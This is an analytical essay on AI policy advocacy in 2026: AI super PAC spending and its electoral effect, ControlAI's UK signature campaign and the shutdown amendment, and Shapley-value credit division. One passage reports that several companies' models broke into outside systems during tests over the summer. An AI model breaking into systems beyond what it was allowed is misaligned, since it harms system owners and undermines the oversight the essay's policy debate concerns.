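Leading the Future set out to beat Bores and he lost, but the result doesn't show whether its spending was the reason. Bores started well behind and finished second, so he may have gained from being the first target of a $100 million campaign, as Weigel thought at the time. Public First's spending may have lifted him to second place, or it may have lost him votes by making him look like Anthropic's candidate. The two sides' advertising could also have cancelled out. Or perhaps most voters cared about other things, and Lasher would have won even if no AI donor had spent money on the race.

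All of these accounts predict the same result. Polls from before and after each wave of advertising would help to tell them apart. But both sides advertised during the same campaign, so even good polls might not distinguish the effect of the attacks from that of the defence.

Which of these accounts is right may also matter less for policy than you would expect from the amounts spent. If Lasher votes on AI much as Bores would have, then neither side's money changed a vote in Congress, even if it affected the primary. The safety side would still have lost a candidate who had already written a frontier AI law, and Lasher may not make AI a priority.

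### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by either network rarely lost their primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's, but its super PACs spent more than half of their candidate money on that race.

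A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed that it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the record by how close each race was. Fairshake won 74 out of 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 out of 18 where the race was competitive. (These add up to one race and two wins fewer than Fairshake's own count.)

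If Fairshake's money had no effect and each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss, Fairshake would have won all 74 of the other races and, on average, nine of the 18, for a win rate of 90%. Its actual rate, by White's count, was 91%. Its 10 wins in the 18 competitive races are too small a sample to reveal much, since they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 78%.

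The super PACs' results look different when measured by money spent rather than races won. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Across crypto and AI super PACs together, safe bets made up 61% of contests but only 18% of spending, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

Win rates are also hard to interpret when two rival networks support the same candidate. American Mission and Defending Our Values both spent money on Kevin Hern, the Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma. If he won, both could count it as a success, though they want opposite things from Congress.

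### The close races in November

White found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all their safe seats. They did much worse in competitive seats. The table covers seven of the competitive races, with spending figures from White, Sataua and Citation Needed.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million for the Republican | None listed | Democrat |
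| Montana 1st | $590,000 for the Republican | None listed | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for the Republican, in her primary | None listed | Democrat |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for the Democrat | $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for the Republican, in his primary | Democrat |
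| Nebraska Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for the Republican, in his primary | Republican |

Leading the Future's preferred candidate won in one of four contests, and Public First's won in two of four. The candidates' party explains these results better than the source of their money. Five of the six Republicans the networks supported lost, and the one who won, in Nebraska, was running against an independent. Both times a network favoured a Democrat, the Democrat won. In three of the seven contests, the networks spent the money in a primary months earlier, so the November result is a weak test of its effect.

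Democrats did well nearly everywhere. They gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). They won a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent just $81,000, and another in Texas, where White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists only crypto money. A network that put most of its close-race money on Republicans would have done badly regardless of its advertisements.

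Anger over data centres is harder to separate from AI spending, because the spending may have added to it. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and seven in ten Americans oppose building them in their own communities (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and used the AI industry's support for Graham against her. About half of that support came from Building the Future, a pro-data-centre super PAC that began advertising in mid-October and is part of the Leading the Future network.

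Graham lost by 4.4 points. A researcher could compare her vote in each county with that of other Republicans on the same ballot. If she did worse than they did, and the gap was widest where people were fighting a proposed data centre, the industry's support probably hurt her. That wouldn't be a victory for safety advocates, since people mostly object to data centres for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

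### How much advertising persuades

Experiments give another reason to doubt that the money decided many seats. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to randomly chosen people in 59 experiments. Seeing an advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where television advertisements ran in a campaign for governor of Texas, and found that the effects were large at first but mostly gone within a week or so.

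*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where they cannot simply follow their party.

Small effects can matter in a close race. If a campaign moves 0.7% of voters from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1.4 points. In a toss-up where the final margin typically lands within eight points of a tie (a standard deviation of eight), that change raises the candidate's chance of winning by about seven percentage points. If the candidate already expects to win by 20 points, it raises the chance by only 0.3 percentage points. If the $5.2 million spent on Graham raised her chance by seven points, it would work out at about $74 million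 per additional seat, ignoring any harm the money did her.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats. That money was nearly wasted if the aim was to change who won.

Super PACs had a better opportunity in primaries than in general elections. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million on the winning side. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. This fits the experiments, though super PACs may also be better at spotting likely winners in primaries. Spending often failed in primaries too. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, and she won by nearly eight points.

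A win also would not show that voters shared the industry's views on regulation. Fortune reported that in the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto super PACs mostly paid for ads with promises to fight President Trump, and that the ads rarely referred to the PACs' own industries.

### Threats and promises to sitting lawmakers

The $8.2 million spent against Bores could change at most one seat directly. But all 535 members of Congress and thousands of state legislators could see what happened to a politician who had written an AI law. If the spending persuaded even 2% of Congress, about 11 members, to drop a proposal, election results would not show that effect.

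Fairshake's strategy relied on this. It raised a huge amount of money, spent some of it punishing opponents of the industry's preferred rules, and gave some to allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in Ohio in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit, and White thinks much of its influence in Congress came from fear of a repeat. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates open to AI regulation, told Axios that he did so because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak. His account is good evidence of donors' motives, but he did not describe a particular lawmaker who had kept quiet.

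Some lawmakers were not deterred. Bores treated the attack as an advertisement for his campaign. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, and Illinois passed a stricter frontier AI law in 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. But the lawmakers who keep going are the ones least likely to be afraid, and the record would not include anyone who gave up on a bill before introducing it.

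The threat is probably weaker now. Brown returned to the Senate in November although the crypto industry had spent $64 million trying to stop him. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) reports that the industry's lobbyists are now meeting resentment from Democrats who are about to take control of both chambers. Sam Altman said in October that the AI industry's political money was clearly not working. Still, Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and a legislator who expects a difficult primary may remember that Bores lost.

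The effect of promising money is just as hard to assess. Fairshake spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in safe or likely seats, all of whom had voted for the industry's main bills. The prospect of this money may have helped bring about those votes, or Fairshake may simply have supported people who already agreed with it. Public First's $15 million for Bores also acted as a promise, since it showed other lawmakers that someone might spend twice as much defending them if the industry attacked them. Given the result of his race, it is unclear how much this reassured them.

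Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing retiring members with those running again. If fear of super PACs deters members, those seeking re-election should introduce fewer AI bills relative to retiring members after a well-publicised attack. State legislatures would provide a larger sample, and AI super PACs were active in only some states' races in 2026, as Jenkins (2026) describes in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, so researchers could also compare states. Other differences could distort these comparisons, because retiring members often have different priorities and super PACs choose where to spend. Interviews with legislative staff about bills they shelved might reveal more, if staff were willing to admit the reason.

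The networks describe their results in ways that suit their strategies. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although the Republicans it had backed in Florida and Alabama lost. Before the election, Leading the Future emphasised the breadth of its support, which then covered more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. It argued that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. On that view, donating to safe incumbents is a way to win goodwill, and the network's record in close races matters little.

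Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, proposed a different test in October. She wanted to see whether candidates who took the industry's money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand the money as a central reason. The second half of her test concerns what politicians believe, which may differ from what happened. If members of Congress conclude that AI money caused Graham's defeat, they may refuse it in 2028, even if she would have lost anyway.

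## Do meetings, signatures and poll numbers predict policy results?

On the evidence so far, meetings, signatures and poll numbers mostly do not predict policy results. In Britain, ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, got 125 politicians to sign a statement in 16 months, but an amendment its supporters proposed did not reach a vote. Four months later the government proposed different powers over AI companies, and it is unclear whether the signatures influenced this.

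Meetings, signatures and poll numbers are intermediate indicators, which can be counted before there is a policy result. Donors want them because a law can take years to pass and most campaigns never get one. A good indicator comes early enough to act on, has predicted results in past campaigns, changes in response to an advocacy group's work, and is hard for the group to inflate.

An indicator can predict results without causing them. Suppose that 10% of bills with at least 100 cosponsors become law, compared with 2% of other bills. Much of that gap could exist because bills that party leaders like attract cosponsors and also get votes. If a group persuades 60 more members to cosponsor a bill the leaders dislike, the bill might pass 100 cosponsors while its chance of becoming law stays close to 2%.

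### The assessment of ControlAI

In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an assessment of ControlAI's outreach to British parliamentarians. Starting in December 2024 with no contacts, about three staff wrote to politicians, briefed them on the risk of human extinction from AI and asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026 they had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting signed after one. Lgonza and the co-author conclude that more money for this outreach would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

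Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this. The ties hardly matter for the number of signatures, since signing was public, but they matter more for the conversion rate, which outsiders cannot check, and for judgements such as which campaigns to compare.

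The conversion rate also accounts for fewer of the signatures than it seems to. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different, unconvinced politician, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting, many of whom probably needed little persuading. Politicians who agree to meet a group they have never heard of are also probably more open to its message than those who ignore the invitation.

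The next table compares ControlAI with the eight other campaigns, using the assessment's figures for signatories, duration and staff.

| Campaign | Signatories | Per year | Per year for each parliamentary staff member | What they signed or joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 94 | 31 | Statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 45 | 22–45 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
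| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 | Call for a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 118 | 6–12 | Motion for a climate law |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 17 | 8–33 | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 9 | 2–3 | Membership of a caucus |
| Results UK | 375 parliamentarians | 9 | 1–2 | Membership of parliamentary groups |
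| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | Not comparable | Not comparable | Online pledge |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | Not comparable | Not comparable | Pledge to vote on climate |

ControlAI gathered signatures quickly, especially for a new group with an unfamiliar subject. But it was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour, the most similar campaign, because its 31 signatures per staff member fall within Zero Hour's range. ControlAI and Zero Hour each signed up about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge signed up 87. Annual averages also favour short campaigns, which have not yet run out of the supporters who are easiest to persuade.

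The sample cannot show whether signatures predict laws. The writers chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so it contains few that collected many signatures and failed. They credit only the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act 2008, and the People's Pledge with legislation or constitutional change. Those two recruited MPs the fastest of the eight, which is mild evidence that fast recruitment predicts success. But public opinion could explain both the speed and the success of the People's Pledge, because before the campaign began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many signatories as ControlAI, and its bill has not become law.

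### What the signatories agreed to

Signing a statement can be anything from a polite gesture to a career risk. Most of the Big Ask's signatures were on an early day motion. MPs sign these motions to show interest, and the Commons rarely debates them. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment because the subject is controversial and the statement calls for regulation.

That rating looks generous. In the statement's first sentence, the signatories note only that scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. In the last, they ask Britain to keep "its promise" to regulate the most powerful systems, so a Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to do what it had already said it would do. Their boldest claim, in the middle sentence, is that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

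The assessment also lists ControlAI as starting with none of six advantages that other campaigns had, such as insider founders or existing public feeling. ControlAI did lack insiders, but the British government had hosted a world summit on extreme AI risks a year earlier, which must have made the subject easier to raise with MPs than with legislators in most other countries.

The writers acknowledge that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway. They still think ControlAI was clearly the major contributor, since parliamentarians had spoken out this strongly only in the UK. That is nearly true by definition for the signatures, because there would have been no statement to sign without ControlAI. It is much less clear how many politicians changed their minds.

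### Backbench support and ministerial power

ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, but ministers control most of what Parliament passes. The assessment compares ControlAI's access to ministers with the industry's, using official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| Measure | AI industry and its supporters | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings on AI, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
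| Ministerial meetings on AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 314 | 0 |
| Organisations with recorded access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |
| AI organisations using outside lobbying firms | 12 | 0 |
| Staff working on the UK government | Teams at more than 50 organisations, plus outside lobbyists | About 3 |

At the science department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 314 industry meetings against 28 would be a ratio of 11 to 1. The 8.7 ratio matches the assessment's total of 350 meetings, which leaves 36 for everyone else.

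The imbalance is large either way, but it is a poor measure of ControlAI's performance. lgonza and the co-author point out that the two sides aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on Parliament and nobody publishes records of MPs' meetings. Companies also see ministers about investment, data centres and government contracts. A fairer test of access would compare the industry's meetings about regulating advanced models with those of all safety groups.

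### What happened to the shutdown amendment

In the assessment, the signatures are an intermediate step toward parliamentary action. Its main example of such action is new clause 12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment in March 2026 and drafted it with ControlAI's input. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs from several parties backed it, but the government did not.

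The clause concerned emergencies in which an AI system compromised important networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Under the full text, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations "may" give a minister power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. If the clause had passed, a minister would still have had to write those regulations. The clause would also have required a report every six months on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

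The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June as one of a large group of amendments. MPs voted on only three amendments that day, and the clause was not one of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. All three lost, with between 246 and 258 MPs voting against each. ControlAI had about 46 signatories in the Commons in May, so it would have needed around 200 more votes to win against a similar number of opponents.

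Peers called for similar emergency powers in September (Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", since people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about superintelligence, also doubted that a switch would protect anyone. That month more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and the government refused (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is a stronger indicator than the original statement because it named a specific bill.

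In mid-October the government added its own clause to the cyber bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. These powers are much closer to the "binding regulation" in ControlAI's statement than to the shutdown power in new clause 12. Someone who predicted in May, from the signatures alone, that the government would soon seek binding powers would have been right.

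But in June the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which one MP raised in the debate on the cyber bill, and over the summer several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. Either could have moved ministers between May and October without ControlAI's help. The bill was not yet law in early December, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

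### Cosponsors, coverage, audiences and protests

Cosponsors are the American equivalent of ControlAI's signatures, and a bill may stall even when a majority of the House cosponsors it. More than 300 of the 435 members cosponsored the Social Security Fairness Act in 2021 and 2022, but it never got a floor vote in that Congress. It became law in January 2025, after 218 members of the next House signed a discharge petition, which forces a vote. A signature on a discharge petition is a much better indicator than cosponsorship because it counts toward forcing a vote and annoys party leaders.

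Meeting counts are even weaker predictors of policy results, since they mainly show that a group is working hard. ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, and the Center for AI Policy also published counts of its meetings.

Media mentions are easy to collect, but a rising count doesn't necessarily mean progress. The shutdown amendment got national coverage when Sobel proposed it, and the idea got more when the government rejected it, so simply counting articles would make the rejection look like further progress.

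Audience size predicts little unless an advocacy group also knows what the audience does next. ControlAI's mailing list has roughly 50,000 British subscribers. They sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Greenpeace's campaign had a similar drop, from 223,737 pledges by voters to 10,315 emails to candidates.

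In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTube channels. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching by weights for the quality of the audience, how accurately the video conveyed its message and how well that message matched what they thought people should hear, then divided by cost. This is better than counting views, but the weights are judgements and can determine the ranking. For example, if 500,000 people each watch six minutes of a $20,000 video, and 300 legislative staff each attend half an hour of a $20,000 briefing series, the video delivers 150 minutes per dollar and the briefings 0.45. The briefings rank higher only if a minute of a staff member's attention is worth more than 333 minutes of an ordinary viewer's. It could easily be worth that much for influencing a bill before a committee this month, and less for changing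 public opinion over ten years.

There is better evidence that protests have an effect. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues compared American districts where it rained on the day of the Tea Party protests in April 2009 with districts where it didn't. Rain kept people at home but was otherwise unrelated to politics. Districts with larger protests gave Republicans more votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party could work through the Republican Party and threaten its politicians with primary challenges. A few hundred people protesting outside an AI company's office can do neither, so the result may not apply to them.

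### Why poll majorities count for less than they seem to

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. When Gallup asked people that year to name the country's most important problem, very few said AI. These results are compatible because people can agree with a proposal that an interviewer reads out without putting AI ahead of prices, immigration and health care.

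Politicians have reason to care more about whether an issue would change people's votes than about which side people take. Suppose 75% of voters support an AI law and 25% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 8% of the opponents. A legislator who votes for the law gains 1.5% of the electorate and loses 2%. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres worked differently because voters could decide on that subject without weighing it against others.

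Strong public support can also take years to produce a result. In October 2011, the Commons voted on a motion for an EU referendum. A majority of the public wanted a referendum, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to support the motion, but it lost by 483 votes to 111, and the referendum did not take place until 2016.

Polls are also a poor measure of one group's work. Events and news coverage move them more than any single campaign does, and a group that commissions its own poll can choose flattering questions. The share of people who name AI without prompting would be a better indicator, particularly if an independent pollster asks the same question every month.

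### Countable pipelines and quiet work

ControlAI and its supporters see the numbers as a strength. Its staff can report how many politicians they contacted, met and signed up, and they argue that more money would increase all three numbers. They also point out that policy experts had warned them politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. The signatures are good evidence that this warning was wrong.

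Critics reply that getting politicians to listen was only part of the problem. They would be more impressed if many signatories made the danger from AI one of their main issues. The two House of Lords debates that the assessment counts among the campaign's results are a modest achievement, because the Lords debates several subjects on most working days. The critics suspect that supporting the government's AI Security Institute or improving safety tests does more good, although neither produces signatures.

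Some of the best-documented cases of influence fit the critics' view. LawAI's analysis of the Blackburn–Cruz deal reached Senate leaders within a day and would have added almost nothing to a count of meetings or signatures. But quiet work can fail just as easily. Another amendment to the cyber bill, the kind of narrow measure experts tend to favour, would have sent technical data on incidents involving AI to the AI Security Institute. It did not get a vote in June either. A group with no meetings or signatures to report can also still claim that it had influence in private.

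ControlAI could make its own numbers much more informative by running a field experiment in which it contacts politicians in random order. Britain's legislatures have well over 1,500 members, and three people cannot contact them all at once, so some would have to wait anyway and no one would have to be skipped. After six months, an evaluator could compare the speeches, written questions and votes of the politicians contacted so far with those of the politicians still waiting.

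## How should credit be divided among groups that all claim the same win?

There is no single correct way to divide the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives the groups shares that add up to one win, but applying it to a real law takes information that nobody has. A donor deciding where to give will learn more by asking what would have happened without each group, including what the other groups would have done instead.

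### Competing claims

Several organisations claim the same two victories: the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 and the passage of California's SB 53 that September. *Success Stories*, a web page by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the Senate vote "ARI's win". Encode claims both victories on its website. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, had announced its leading role in May, before the Senate took up the moratorium. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) names four leaders of the campaign for SB 53. One of them is Secure AI Project, whose role Tom Steyer's campaign later described in *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*.

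| Organisation | Outcome | Description of its role |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Senate vote | "led the campaign to stop it" |
| Encode | Senate vote | "built and still run the historic coalition" |
| Common Sense Media | Senate vote | "led a coalition of 77" groups, together with Encode and two others |
| Encode | SB 53 | "formally sponsored and helped pass" |
| Economic Security California Action | SB 53 | Campaign "led by" Senator Wiener, itself, Encode and Secure AI Project |
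| Secure AI Project | SB 53 | "sponsored" (the candidate's word) |

Most of these statements can be true at once. The opponents of the moratorium formed several overlapping coalitions, and "led" has no fixed meaning. "Sponsored" is easier to check because California's legislature records who sponsors a bill, but credit still depends on how far back the account goes. Economic Security California Action describes a "multi-year campaign" but leaves out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53.

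ARI's claims grew after the vote. On the day of the vote, MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI had "helped to organize" a letter-writing coalition of state legislators and "helped to gather" over 25,000 signatures. On the later page, ARI claims to have coordinated the legislators' letter and gathered the signatures. Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) names Accountable Tech and Public Citizen as joint organisers of that petition.

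Two weeks after the Axios article, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) listed the same three groups among the organisers and reported a larger total. The 60,000 signatures probably include the 25,000, so adding the two figures would count many people twice.

ARI also states that the moratorium "likely would have passed" without "ARI and other advocacy organizations". This claim about all the groups together is easier to defend than a claim about ARI alone, but a donor who reads it next to the words "ARI's win" could easily miss the difference. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, was more cautious: "We don't have the counterfactual here".

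### Three groups and one law

The example is again a chamber of 80 members where a bill needs 41 votes. Three groups, A, B and C, each win over some members who would otherwise have voted no. The table shows how the credit changes with the number of votes the bill would have had without them.

| Votes without the groups | Votes won by A, B and C | What the bill needs to pass | Counterfactual impact of A, B and C | Shapley values of A, B and C |
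|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4, 4, 4 | All three groups | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 38 | 4, 4, 4 | Any one group | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 30 | 8, 4, 4 | A, and either B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Suppose three groups campaign for a bill and it passes. If the bill needed all three, each group's counterfactual impact is one law, so their impacts add up to three laws although only one passed. If any one group would have been enough, their impacts add up to zero.

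A group's Shapley value is its average share of the credit over every order in which the groups could join the campaign one at a time. In each order, the group that brings the bill to 41 votes gets all the credit for the law. Three groups can join in six orders. In the last row of the table, A brings the bill to 41 votes in the four orders in which it joins second or third. If A joins first, the next group gets the credit, and that group is B in one order and C in the other. So A gets four sixths of the credit, and B and C get one sixth each. In the other two rows the groups are interchangeable, so each gets a third.

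The fight over the moratorium may have resembled the last row. Suppose Senator Blackburn would have abandoned her deal with Ted Cruz only if she heard from both conservative activists and someone who explained the legal loophole. LawAI and the privacy group EPIC could each have explained it. The activists would then get two thirds of the credit, and LawAI one sixth. If only LawAI could have reached her in time, its share would be half. If the activists alone would have persuaded her, LawAI's share would be zero. Calculating the Shapley value therefore requires a judgment about what Blackburn would have done after hearing from each combination of groups.

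### Problems with Shapley values

Three groups can form eight combinations, counting the one in which nobody acts. The more than 130 organisations in the coalition that opposed the moratorium could form more than 10^39. An evaluator can observe the result of only one combination, and would have to guess the rest or treat many organisations as a single group.

The shares also depend on how an evaluator counts the groups. If a law needs two groups to pass, each gets half the credit. If one of them splits into two organisations and the law needs both, each of the three gets a third, so the two new organisations have two thirds between them. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) acknowledges this flaw while defending the method. It matters in advocacy because many groups are legally two organisations. ARI, a 501(c)(4), has a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, and an evaluator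 who counted them separately could increase their combined share without either doing more work.

Effort does not affect the shares either. Sempere imagines someone who hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and phones a friend who provides all the money and labor. If the project would not have happened without the call, the caller gets half the credit, the same as if they had also paid half the cost and done half the work. Similarly, an advocate who forwarded LawAI's analysis to a Senate office could get as much credit as the researchers who wrote it. Sempere shows that no rule can fix these problems while keeping all the properties that define the Shapley value, such as shares that add up to the total.

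For a donor, the bigger problem is that the shares describe the past. Suppose groups A, B and C were all necessary for a law, and each gets a third of the credit. If A now has enough money for its next campaign and B is about to close, another dollar for A may achieve nothing, while a dollar for B could save the campaign. Other donors' plans matter too. Todd (2018) points out in *Doing good together* that if one donor leaves a funding gap, others may fill it later, and that a donor who fills it frees the others to support something else.

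### The debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, have argued about shared credit for years. Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that if five organisations are all necessary and each takes full credit, together they claim 500% of the result. They may then spend more than the result is worth. Suppose a law is worth $5 million and three groups must each spend $2 million to get it passed. Each can report turning $2 million into $5 million, but together they have spent $6 million.

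Halstead (2018), in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, argues that each group did have the full impact, but that the impacts should not be added up, because what would have happened without one group is a different question from what would have happened without any of them. In the example, a donor deciding whether to fund all three groups should refuse. But if two of the groups have already spent their money, a donor should give the third its $2 million, because without it a law worth $5 million won't pass.

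Credit is harder to divide when nobody has committed yet. In a comment on Halstead's essay, a reader imagines two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each donor assumes that the other will pay into the joint project, each compares 15 with 10 and chooses the joint project, so together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Shapley values give the better answer here because each donor would get 7.5 units of credit for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

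The philosopher Toby Ord used the same numbers to show that Shapley values can also mislead. If the other donor has already paid for half of the joint project, completing it adds 15 units, while funding a separate project adds only 10. A donor who compared only Shapley values would still choose the separate project. Sempere replies that donors who always complete what others have started are easy to exploit, because someone can commit early to a favourite cause to draw in their money.

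Defenders of counterfactual reasoning answer that donors go wrong only when they treat each other's choices as fixed. If one donor's decision to fund a separate project would lead the other to do the same, the true comparison is 20 units against 15. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues that accounting for such responses resolves every apparent counterexample. This is right in principle, but it can be hard to do, since groups often don't know each other's plans. A reader of the 2026 essay sensibly suggests using a rule like the Shapley value to divide credit and counterfactual reasoning to guide decisions.

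If any one of three groups would have been enough to secure the win, none of them individually changed the outcome, yet it would be odd to conclude that all three should have done nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act that helps nobody by itself can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes how philosophers have continued to dispute this.

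Advocacy groups cannot know in advance which of them will turn out to be unnecessary. If each group has an independent 50% chance of winning over its four members, and one group's success is enough to pass the bill, the chance that all of them fail is 12.5% with three groups and 25% with two. Each of the three groups therefore raises the bill's chance of passing by 12.5 percentage points, even if the final count makes it look redundant.

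### Reasons to overstate and understate

Groups that live on donations need victories to show their donors. Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, once appealed for money by explaining that the organisation would have to close if it did not raise more within 30 days. The appeal described its work as "extremely important". A director in that position has little reason to add that another group might have done the same work. Industry groups also have to satisfy the people who pay them. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Defining the Future of Business*, an annual report, claims that the Chamber "won House passage" of the moratorium that the Senate later removed. (Super PACs described their 2026 results just as selectively.)

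Legislators want laws to look like their own work, and advocates who will need their help again have reason to go along. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) thanks four senators for their leadership, and Economic Security California Action praises Wiener's "tireless leadership". This praise may be deserved, but it is weak evidence of who did what.

Advocates cannot always publish proof of their influence. Someone who drafted a clause in confidence for a policymaker's office would lose that office's trust by releasing the emails that prove it, so outsiders cannot tell a true claim of private influence from a false one.

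Safety advocates may also hide their role to protect allies. The votes that mattered on the moratorium were Republican, and according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, some people usually favour whatever "doomers" oppose. A Republican senator might therefore have found it harder to oppose the moratorium if safety groups had visibly led the campaign against it. The same commentary presumes that concern about catastrophic risk had a large effect in the background. That may be true, but the lack of public evidence fits both a hidden effect and no effect.

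Opponents can gain from exaggerating the safety groups' power. A trade association or super PAC will raise money more easily against a powerful lobby than against a handful of people, and it can attack a law as the work of outside donors without discussing what the law does.

### Checks on the claims

The most useful check is to record claims in advance. Before a vote, each group could give an evaluator a dated note naming the legislators it expects to persuade, the arguments it will use and the other groups trying to persuade the same people. If the moratorium's opponents had done this in June 2025, an evaluator could now see which of them had been trying to persuade Blackburn.

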